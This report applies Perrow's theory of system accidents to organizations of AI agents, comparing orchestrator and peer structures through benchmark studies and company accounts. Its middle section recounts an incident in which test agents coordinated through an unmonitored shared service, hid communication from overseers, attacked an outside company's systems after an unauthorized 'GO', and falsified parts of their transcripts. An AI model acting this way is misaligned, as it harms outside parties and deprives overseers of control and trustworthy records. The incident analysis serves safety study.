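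A pause gives people and programs time to catch up, and the E-Mini halt shows that even five seconds can be enough for programs. Like the right to stop a landing, a pause works only where stopping is safe, so a hospital's computers could not pause like this. The pause also has to start automatically if the failure spreads faster than people can react. Knight's staff could have stopped the servers at any time, but they looked for the cause instead.

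Making a change in stages, with a wait between them, slows the spread of a mistake. Suppose a company with 20 regions changes one at a time and waits half an hour after each. A fault that shows up immediately then affects only one region, but a good change takes nine and a half hours to reach the last one. If the company instead changes the regions in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, with the same wait between groups, the last group gets the change after two hours, but a fault that stays hidden for an hour has reached 7 regions by the time it appears.

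An urgent correction cannot wait that long, so a company needs a faster route for corrections, but a mistaken correction can spread along it just as fast. Knight's removal of the new software was such a mistake. An off switch like the one at Google Cloud is safer, because it can do only one thing and engineers can test that in advance. Staging also has to include the conditions that set off the fault. Both Knight and Google installed their software gradually, but this did not reveal the fault because the dangerous part was not in use yet. Google now wants new features to start switched off, so that it can turn them on gradually as well.

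Running on the last good state means the parts keep following their latest working instructions when the center fails. Amazon's running virtual servers did this and had no trouble during the outage. DynamoDB might have done so too if the clean-up program had never deleted a plan still in use. It would then have run on an old list of machines, which might have made some connections fail, but probably not all.

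The old instructions gradually go out of date, though. Amazon's leases lasted only minutes, and a list of machines is useful only while most of them still work. After the outage, Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. That removed the danger of another clash, but Amazon then had to find another way to update the hundreds of thousands of address records that DynamoDB and similar services depend on.

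## Whether AI agents make organizations more complex and more tightly coupled

The programs behind the failures in markets and networks could take only steps someone had written for them. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do to the agents around it. That seems to put agent organizations deep in Perrow's dangerous cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Some researchers applied his theory to AI before companies made much use of agents.

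Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI is among the technologies that can disrupt established governance when companies introduce them quickly across many sectors or under competitive pressure. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, made the stronger claim that a normal accident would eventually happen, because AI systems were already highly complex and would become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly.

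Both steps of that argument need more support. Interactive complexity concerns how parts affect each other, so a language model that is hard to understand from the inside may add very little of it if the model only sorts incoming mail. Agents can also interact directly without being tightly coupled. Two agents that exchange one message a day have plenty of time to correct a mistake.

How soon an inevitable accident is likely to happen also matters. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Shrivastava and colleagues' objection that inevitability has no practical importance if the accident is likely to happen long after the system is retired. Suppose an arrangement of agents averages one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation. A company that runs it for five years has about a 0.5% chance of an accident. But software is easy to copy, and 10,000 companies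 running the same arrangement for five years should expect about 50 accidents in total.

### Two versions of the dilemma

Williams and Yampolskiy attribute to Perrow a dilemma that differs from his. Perrow took a system's complexity and coupling as given and asked what kind of authority would suit them. In Williams and Yampolskiy's version, centralizing an organization makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralizing it does the reverse.

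Suppose twelve agents work on one task. If each can message every other, something unexpected might happen through any of 66 channels. If they communicate only with an orchestrator, there are only 12 channels, which are much easier to check. But all twelve agents then depend on the orchestrator, and one wrong instruction can reach them all at once, as the faulty policy did at Google Cloud.

This pattern has exceptions. Agents with separate authority can still be tightly coupled if they depend on the same resource, as the cost agent and the routing agent do in the database example. An orchestrator does not reduce complexity if the workers can affect each other through files or tools that it does not monitor.

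Which version fits depends on what the agents are working on. If they run a chemical plant, Perrow's fits better, because rearranging the agents will not slow the chemical reaction. If they write software or answer customers, most of the connections between them are messages and shared files. Whoever decides which agent reports to which therefore decides much of how complex and tightly coupled the organization is, as Williams and Yampolskiy's version implies. Their version also allows a compromise, in which a designer mixes the two structures, for example by giving each small group of agents its own orchestrator, and accepts a moderate amount of both problems.

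Elsewhere in the same paper, Williams and Yampolskiy say that decentralization lets operators decide quickly, whereas Perrow expected quick decisions to come from the top of the organization. The models of delay support Williams and Yampolskiy, at least where an agent can act safely on its own information.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed an organization that nobody had designed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in tens of thousands of separate runs, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Investigators from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through a shared service that supplied them with software. About 700 went on to attack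 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had divided its system into modules, as Perrow recommended, but the shared service connected them, like the shaft between the pump room and the engine room on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. Unlike the leaking oil, the agents were looking for a way to finish their tasks, and they found other agents useful. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes this behavior grew out of training that allowed agents to work together. If so, an engineer who examined only the system's layout would have missed part of the cause. Designers who separate agents also have to test whether the agents will find a way around the separation.

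One agent soon became something like an orchestrator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents also used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to coordinate. Once, the others waited when an agent asked them to hold, but another time an agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. The group had some central authority and much local initiative, but no reliable rule for whose commands to follow.

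The people in charge did not learn what was happening until much later. The dates below come from the OpenAI summary and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents in the shared service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI observes message board activity |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
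| July 8 | Agents start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
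| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The response delay depends on what counts as the first sign of failure. OpenAI began to stop the tests within about a day of the alert on July 19. But that was eight days after the attack began, and about eight weeks after a team first noticed the messages. A planner that could produce a perfect response in a second would have saved at most about a day, because nobody asked for a response until July 19.

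As at Heizel, the people who made the decisions had not seen the early signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. When Hugging Face announced the incident, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved.

Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI was judging its own system, which it had improved with hindsight.

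Perrow might not have called this a system accident, although several failures interacted in a way nobody expected, including tasks that were impossible to solve, unknown flaws in the shared service and early signs that did not reach the right people. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, which may be the kind of avoidable mistake that led Perrow not to count Chernobyl as a system accident. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public product could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can create hidden connections, but weak evidence of how often they will in an ordinary company.

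### Speed and the people who supplied slack

Faster action tightens coupling unless whoever has to respond also speeds up. In the five days after the new message board appeared, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. A person would have had to read one every six seconds without sleeping to keep up.

The group itself grew more slowly. METR counted 53 agents posting after three hours and 76 after six. At that pace, the number would double in about six hours, whereas the faulty policy at Google Cloud reached every region within seconds. The growth also depended partly on OpenAI, which launched more agents on July 10 and 11. A person who had understood the first day's messages would have had time to act before the attack. In this case, hidden connections were a bigger obstacle for the people in charge than speed was.

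People who work between two steps of a process often add slack without meaning to. A clerk who puts a strange invoice aside until morning gives everyone a night to notice the mistake. An agent that pays the invoice at once removes both that delay and a check by someone who might have found the invoice strange. Replacing people this way mainly tightens coupling. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene when something goes wrong.

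Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, try to turn this concern into a rule that a company can check. They start from the cyberneticist Ashby's "law of requisite variety", which holds that a controller's range of responses must be at least as wide as the range of disturbances it faces. In their version, the range of situations that staff can handle, multiplied by how much their tools extend it, must be at least as large as the range of behavior the agents produce at their busiest. If a team can deal with 30 kinds of problem in an hour and its agents produce 600, its tools must multiply the team's capacity by at least 20.

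"Kinds of problem" are hard to count, so the numbers would be rough. But the rule shows why a company can lose control by getting better at using agents. If it automates the release of new agents, the range of their interactions grows, but its staff can't handle any more than before. Telukunta and colleagues call this the "zero-touch deployment paradox".

They also report that 82% of documented agent failures in real use involved more than one of four levels: the single agent, the group of agents, the people supervising them and the company's whole fleet. This is consistent with failures spreading between levels. But they classified the failures themselves to support their own framework, and we can't tell from the figure whether failures spread any less in organizations of people.

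Removing people can also make an organization simpler. Agents that start every job with the same fixed instructions will not drift into different ways of working, as the pilots and radar crew over Iraq did, though agents that keep notes from one job to the next might.

### Shared tools and free-text messages

Shared memory and tools raise both complexity and coupling. If one agent changes a file that another reads, it can change the other's behavior without either of them sending a message, and a diagram of who reports to whom would not show the connection. Biologists call this kind of coordination "stigmergy", as when an ant follows a trail left by other ants. According to OpenAI, the unauthorized communication between its agents often began when an agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a reminder to itself, and other agents found it.

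The coupling comes from limited capacity. On July 4, agents that were supposed to be independent sent so much traffic to the shared service that it stopped working for all of them. A company can often avoid this by giving groups of agents separate stores and separate limits, although the agents then benefit less from each other's work. This is far cheaper than rebuilding a reactor.

Free-text messages add complexity because a language model will produce some interpretation of almost anything. Reid and colleagues described risks in 2025 that include misunderstanding, lost information and conversations that repeat without progress. If each handover between agents drops a warning 5% of the time, the warning survives ten handovers only about 60% of the time.

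Free text also makes it unclear which messages are orders. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm an outside company's systems, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and carried on. A simple program that accepts commands only from a fixed list of senders would have ignored the message.

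But a program that rejects everything unexpected is brittle, as Google's Service Control was. An agent that receives an incomplete instruction might instead ask about it or make a reasonable guess. Free text can therefore loosen coupling by letting agents tolerate small errors, even while it raises complexity.

The added complexity makes failures harder to trace. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that even strong models are unreliable at identifying which agent or step caused a task to fail. This makes local authority harder to use, because an organization cannot easily defer to the agent closest to the fault if it does not know where the fault is.

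Testing agents one at a time will not reveal all of these problems. Telukunta and colleagues describe experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 agents played coordination games and developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes that even perfectly aligned agents, which do exactly what their designers want, can fail as a group because of feedback and how they are connected. The database example shows how this hypothesis could be true.

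### Many agents with the same model

Organizations often have several people check important work because different people are unlikely to make the same mistake, but agents that run on one model may all make the same mistake. Such common-mode connections add to complexity. They also tighten coupling, because a spare agent can't replace a failed one if both fail in the same situation.

Suppose five agents check every payment, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, only one error in 100,000 gets past all five. If they always miss the same errors, one in ten gets past, and the other four agents add nothing to the first. Even if only a tenth of each agent's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, about one error in 100 gets past them, and adding more agents with the same blind spot would not lower that rate by much.

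Reid and colleagues call the danger "monoculture collapse". *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market follow each other and make prices unstable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. These works explain how agents could fail together, but a company cannot use a scenario to measure how much its own agents overlap.

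The July incident offers some evidence. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents with the same abilities therefore got stuck on the same group of tasks and looked for help in similar ways.

The agents also shared a false belief that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, and most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents resembled the pilots at Volk Field, who all acted on the same false premise. But the belief came from a published paper about the test and spread through the message board, so we can't tell how much the shared model contributed. Some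 agents also refused to join the attack, so even very similar agents do not always fail together.

The same problem can affect the investigators. METR's staff had too much material to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, though it found no case of this.

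A company can use different models to do the work and to check it. That should make shared blind spots less likely, but it will not prevent mistakes that come from a common instruction or source of information.

### Pausing, copying and rolling back

Agents have some advantages over both people and reactors. A paused agent does not get tired or lose its place, as a person might, or keep producing heat, as a reactor does after shutdown. A company can copy an agent to replace a failed one, or try out a risky change on a copy first. It can also record every action and restore files to an earlier state. All of this adds slack, so an organization that uses these options well could be more loosely coupled than a human one doing the same work.

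Records also reduce complexity after a failure. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, while the investigators at Three Mile Island had nothing like this for the operators. But METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small and obvious ways. A misleading record can be worse than none, and Williams and Yampolskiy make the same point about software that explains its own failures. They recall that two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

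Stopping agents can take a long time when there are many copies. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On July 29, they found another version still running and shut it down too. Copying gives an organization spare agents, but somebody must keep track of where the copies are.

Restoring an earlier state does not remove the cause of a failure. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it rebuilt the shared service in early July, but new agents had set up another message board by July 8. A company also cannot roll back what it does not control. Rebuilding OpenAI's systems could not make Hugging Face's private data secret again.

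A pause is more useful if staff can make it before they have diagnosed the problem. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight Capital's engineers did the reverse, although waiting 30 minutes would have been too long in their case. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down the activity in severe cases without needing a human decision.

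Telukunta and colleagues suggest a more gradual method, in which agents lose some of their freedom after too many mistakes. For example, a company might accept 20 wrong refunds a month. After the twentieth, a person would have to approve every refund until the next month. The company keeps the speed of its agents until they reach the limit, and human approval then restores some slack. But only mistakes that somebody notices count toward the limit, so the method would respond slowly to a hidden interaction.

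How tightly coupled an agent organization is therefore depends heavily on what its agents can change. If they edit a copy of a program and a person reviews the result before anyone uses it, they may interact in unexpected ways, but there is time to discard the work and start again. This resembles Perrow's description of a university. If the same agents can send payments or change a live network, their interactions are just as hard to foresee, and a mistake may do damage before a pause takes effect.

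## Experiments comparing central orchestrators with teams of peers

With AI agents, researchers can repeat a task with the same models and tools and change only who decides, whereas an accident report cannot show what would have happened if someone else had been in charge. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly with tasks such as answering financial questions or writing code.

### One agent, an orchestrator or a group of peers

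Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out the largest of these comparisons, with 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared five structures:

- One agent does all the work.
- Three separate agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
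- An orchestrator divides the task among three workers, checks their results and can send them out again, for up to five rounds.
- Three peers work on the task, debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- In a hybrid, an orchestrator is in charge but the workers can also message each other.

Every structure had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so a team could not do better simply by using more computation. Its members had to share the budget, and every message between them used some of it.

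The table gives the share of tasks completed in five of the six benchmarks, averaged over the models.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

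Teams did best on financial research because the work divides easily. An orchestrator could assign one worker to the news, another to company filings and a third to the firm's operations, and none had to wait for the others. A single agent researched these topics one after another and covered less.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, an agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, lay out the stone and craft the object. The orchestrator split this into three assignments. One worker researched the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, and another checked the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third did anything necessary, and the messages used up budget that the agents needed for planning.

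Peers beat the orchestrator on web research and office work, but only by three or four percentage points. Kim and colleagues think peers suit web research because they can explore several directions at once.

In the sixth benchmark, where agents work by typing commands into a computer terminal, a single agent completed 34% of the tasks and the orchestrator's team completed 28%. Under each structure, each model attempted only 20 of these tasks and only 20 of the software repairs. One model's score on 20 tasks could easily be off by 20 points, so the averages over eight models are more informative, but still rough.

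A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once one agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks alone, adding agents tended to make results worse, because there was less room to improve and coordination took as much work as before. This was the most robust result in the study. Kim and colleagues also found that teams lost more efficiency on tasks with many tools, but they consider this tentative because they had only six benchmarks.

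### What error amplification measures

The study reports "error amplification" relative to a single agent, which counts as 1. The figure is 17.2 for separate agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrator's team. Based on these figures, an orchestrator seems to prevent about three quarters of the failures that separate agents would have.

The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produced along the way. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed at 53% of the tasks on average, and no team could fail even twice as often.

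Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If one agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and a team fails 60, the ratio is 1.2. They report a ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates give 1.18 for separate agents, 1.01 for the orchestrator's team and 0.98 for peers. The orchestrator's team and the peers did about equally well by this measure, although the peers had almost twice as much error amplification. The peers may have made more mistakes and then corrected them.

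Error amplification was also a weak predictor of success once the analysis accounted for other features of each structure. This does not prove that error amplification is harmless, because each structure had a single value for it across all tasks, so the analysis could hardly separate its effect from those of the other differences among the five structures. In an emergency, error amplification could matter more than the final success rate, because a team that spends time on its own mistakes responds later.

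There is better evidence that checking helps. Teams in which an orchestrator or a peer reviewed the work averaged 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent. In financial research, where numbers are easy to check, the reduction was 31%. Agents that worked separately made about 5% more errors than a single agent. The orchestrator was especially good at catching omissions. Agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases when working alone, 11% as peers and 8% under an orchestrator.

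The hybrid mixes central and local authority. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% under the orchestrator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in the hybrid. The hybrid also needed 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for the orchestrator's team and 7 for a single agent. Yet its average success rate was only about one point below that of the orchestrator's team, a difference that could be due to chance. Perrow suspected that chemical plants could combine the two kinds of authority only at continuous expense, and the hybrid's extra turns and coordination failures fit that description.

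### Larger teams and newer models

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. With *n* agents, they estimate it as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the budget stays the same, each agent can do less thinking per turn, and they concluded that this becomes a serious problem beyond three or four agents. But the limit varies. When they tried teams of up to nine, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

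*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that about eight agents was an efficient team size for building applications. The average number of tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write) per agent fell as teams grew to about that size, then rose as they grew further. This result concerns team size, not who makes the decisions. The studies also measure different things, and *ForestBench* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified way to compare whole runs of multi-agent systems.

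The revised version of the study by Kim and colleagues adds three newer models, tested only on web research.

| Model | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The orchestrator and the peers tied with one model, and each won with one of the others. Each figure is based on 100 tasks or fewer, so even the larger gaps could partly be luck. Kim and colleagues had derived a formula that picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back from the main data. For the three newer models, it always picked the hybrid, which never came first.

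If the 45% threshold holds, teams will lose their advantage on many of these tasks as single agents improve. Companies may then give agents harder tasks, where one agent again fails more often than not, so teams will not necessarily disappear.

A strong model also helped slightly less as the orchestrator than as the workers. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator. With OpenAI's models, a strong orchestrator with weak workers completed 19% of the web tasks, and a weak orchestrator with strong workers completed 21%. The teams with strong workers also did better with Anthropic's models and with Google's, by five points in each case. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that a team can rely on a strong orchestrator and weak workers.

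### Teams with a faulty member

The agents in these tests made only the mistakes they would normally make. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead made one agent in each team faulty on purpose. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now so old that the exact numbers are mostly of historical interest.

The researchers used six existing systems with two to five agents each. In the linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next. In the flat ones, agents exchange messages as equals, and in the hierarchical ones, an agent above the others judges or combines their work. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages, and they did not tell the other agents.

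Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical teams, averaged over coding, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. The paper's conclusion, however, gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, depending on how the researchers introduced the mistakes. The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

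The hierarchical teams may have done better partly because they had a spare agent, which is a form of slack, and not only because they had an agent in charge. In one hierarchical system, two agents debate and a third judges between them, so if one debater is faulty, a good one remains. A linear team with an analyst, a coder and a tester has no second coder if the first is faulty.

The main experiment also never made the judge faulty. In one flat and one linear system, Huang and colleagues compared a faulty agent that assigns tasks with a faulty agent that carries them out. Coding scores were lower with the faulty task-giver than with the faulty worker, at 25.3 versus 29.3 in the flat system and 22.0 versus 26.8 in the linear one. An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake, but workers are less likely to catch the orchestrator's because their role is to follow instructions.

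Agents also trusted what others wrote about their work more than the work itself. A comment saying that a bug had been fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting a faulty line of code, much as the valve light misled operators at Three Mile Island. An orchestrator that reads only reports, not the underlying work, would be especially easy to fool.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every agent that it could challenge the others' work, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. The table shows the share of coding problems that a linear team of three agents solved.

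| Remedy | Faulty instructions | Faulty messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Agents may challenge each other | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| An inspector checks all messages | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Without any faulty agent, the team solved 76.2%. The right to challenge is a form of local authority, and the inspector is a form of central control. Each recovered most of the loss caused by faulty agents, and they worked slightly better together. But an inspector that reads everything slows all the work, and the experiment did not measure how long the checks took.

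Some planted errors improved the result. In one case, an agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the coder then fixed both that error and an older one in the same program. An obvious error can thus prompt a useful check, while a subtle one goes undetected.

### Stars, trees and open networks

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared two centralized layouts with two decentralized ones. In a star, one planner directs all the agents. In a tree, a top planner directs subordinate planners, which direct the agents. In a graph, the agents talk to each other directly, and in a chain, each passes its decision to the next. The agents wrote research proposals together, and a language model graded the results.

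The graph did best and used tokens most efficiently, but the star's score was similar. The tree did worst and used many tokens. The star and the tree are both centralized but scored very differently, so the tree's extra layer of planners may have mattered more than whether control was central. Every instruction and report has to pass through that layer, where details can get lost.

In a separate test of planning methods, discussion among several agents scored worst on every measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the planning group may have been too large.

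These results come from small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3, and the study compared layouts on only one kind of task. The study also shows that how well a team's members seem to cooperate can be a poor guide to how well the team performs. In a Minecraft building task, one Llama model had the highest coordination score of the five models tested (75 out of 100) but the lowest task score (0.21).

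### How two companies organized their agents

Companies that run agents commercially have also described which structures worked for them. Their accounts cover longer jobs than the benchmarks do, but the companies chose what to report and have products to sell.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a web research system run by an orchestrator, called the lead agent. On the company's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. In one example, the team found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

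Much of this gain may come from using more tokens. According to Anthropic, its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. In a public test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues matched the token budgets on a similar test, the team with an orchestrator did no better than a single agent.

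The lead agent delegated well only after Anthropic taught it how. Early versions sent out 50 workers for simple questions or gave vague instructions. In research on a computer chip shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Small changes to the lead agent could also change the workers' behavior unpredictably.

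As of June 2025, the lead agent waited for a whole group of workers to finish before it did anything else. It could not redirect them in the meantime, and they could not coordinate with each other. Suppose three workers need 2, 3 and 20 minutes, and the first discovers that the third is searching for something that doesn't exist. The lead agent will not act on this until the 20 minutes are over. That delay wastes some time and money on a research report, but in the database example, the servers would have crashed long before the lead agent received any report of the problem.

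Anthropic knew about this bottleneck and expected later systems to let agents work without waiting, but warned that this would make it harder to keep the agents' information consistent and stop errors from spreading between them. It also advised against using teams for work with many dependencies between agents, which included most coding at the time.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used large teams of agents for coding. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) described hundreds of agents working on a single project and writing more than a million lines of code. One of the projects was a web browser.

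Cursor first tried agents of equal rank that coordinated through locks. A lock lets only one agent at a time change something they all share. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of the company's post, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three would have. They waited for each other, left locks unreleased or failed while holding one.

A calculation shows how locks can have this effect. Suppose each job takes ten minutes of private work and then five minutes with the lock. One agent can finish four jobs an hour, and three can finish up to 12. Adding more agents doesn't raise that total, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time.

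Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the same thing in the meantime. This was less fragile, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. No agent took responsibility for getting the whole project to work.

Cursor ended up with a hierarchy. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog entry named after Lin's post, describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. According to Willison, hundreds of workers could then change the same code with few conflicts. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which summarizes a later Cursor post, describes a similar hierarchy for thousands of agents and mentions that the company had to deal with synchronization problems.

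This is evidence that equal agents can get stuck for lack of direction. It is weaker evidence for hierarchy in general, since Cursor also changed other things between its attempts and did not publish a controlled comparison. The number of lines is a poor measure of the code's quality. The blogger embedding-shape objected in *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* that the company implied success without enough evidence. By February 2026, Cursor was offering long-running agents to paying customers (Cursor, *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

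Cursor's tree of planners also did much better than the one that Zhu and colleagues tested. Newer models may be better at delegating, and a project with a million lines of code has far more independent parts than a research proposal. An extra layer of planners is more likely to be worth adding when one planner cannot keep track of the whole job.

### Coordination without an emergency

Some of these results fit Perrow's chart. Financial research divides into parts that hardly affect each other, and a delay in one part does no harm. Perrow thought that either centralized or decentralized authority would suit such linear and loosely coupled work, and the orchestrator and the peers did almost equally well.

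The steps of the Minecraft tasks must come in a fixed order, which is one feature of tight coupling. A single agent did best, and that is the most centralized arrangement possible, since one decision-maker sees everything and sends no messages. But among the teams, peers did better than the orchestrator, which Perrow's argument does not predict. It is also easy to assign each task to a cell after seeing the scores, and Perrow worried about this circularity in his own classification.

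The tests bear more on Perrow's claim that an organization can hardly have both centralized and decentralized authority. The hybrid worked about as well as the orchestrator's team but needed far more messages, and the faulty coding team did best when it had both an inspector and a right to challenge. Agents can evidently work under both kinds of authority, but none of these tests required a team to decide within seconds whose command should prevail.

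The teams also did not have to contain a spreading failure. A wrong answer to one financial question does not make the next question harder, and an agent that breaks a program in a test damages only a copy. Huang and colleagues planted faults from the start and scored the final answer regardless of how long the team took. The terminal tasks do have time limits, and the orchestrator's team did worse than a single agent on them, but the sample is too small to show that the time limits caused this.

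Ranking teams by success rate can put them in the wrong order for an emergency. Suppose a failure has reached ten servers and the number affected doubles every two minutes. One team finds the right repair 60% of the time but takes ten minutes, by which point 320 servers are down. Another finds it 50% of the time but takes two minutes, when 20 servers are down, and it can try again if the first repair fails. A benchmark that counts only correct repairs would give the first team the higher score.

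## Whether fast central replanning escapes the dilemma

Perrow's doubts about central control came partly from the limits of human managers. A central AI could read far more than they can and revise everyone's instructions within seconds. If the AI also understood a failure as well as the people closest to it, an organization would no longer have to choose between central and local authority.

### A manager who can read everything

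Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagined a company in which every worker and manager is an AI, using Google as his example. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and dashboards. An AI version of him could pay attention to as much as its chips allowed. Copies of it could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. A central version, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw.

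This would remove several of Perrow's difficulties. The center would know what the workers know, and the workers would share its judgment and goals, so they would have no reason to exaggerate in their reports. Patel also expects AIs to exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other, which he thinks would end nearly all miscommunication.

Patel was writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25% sure his picture was roughly right. In a footnote, he wondered whether firms would prefer their AIs to keep communicating in separate tokens, because having to compress information produces insight, though compression also loses details.

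Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give an economic version of the argument. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that no central planner could collect all the knowledge scattered among people who know their own time and place. They think AI weakens this objection to central planning because it can turn much local knowledge into data that a company can copy. An early example, from before modern AI, is the 1980s computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

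AI also lets headquarters process more of what it receives. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of local units and *K* is the number that headquarters can handle. *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *α* is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Suppose a company has 100 shops and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only ten shops, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that centralizing pays. If headquarters can handle all 100, an increase of just over 20% is enough.

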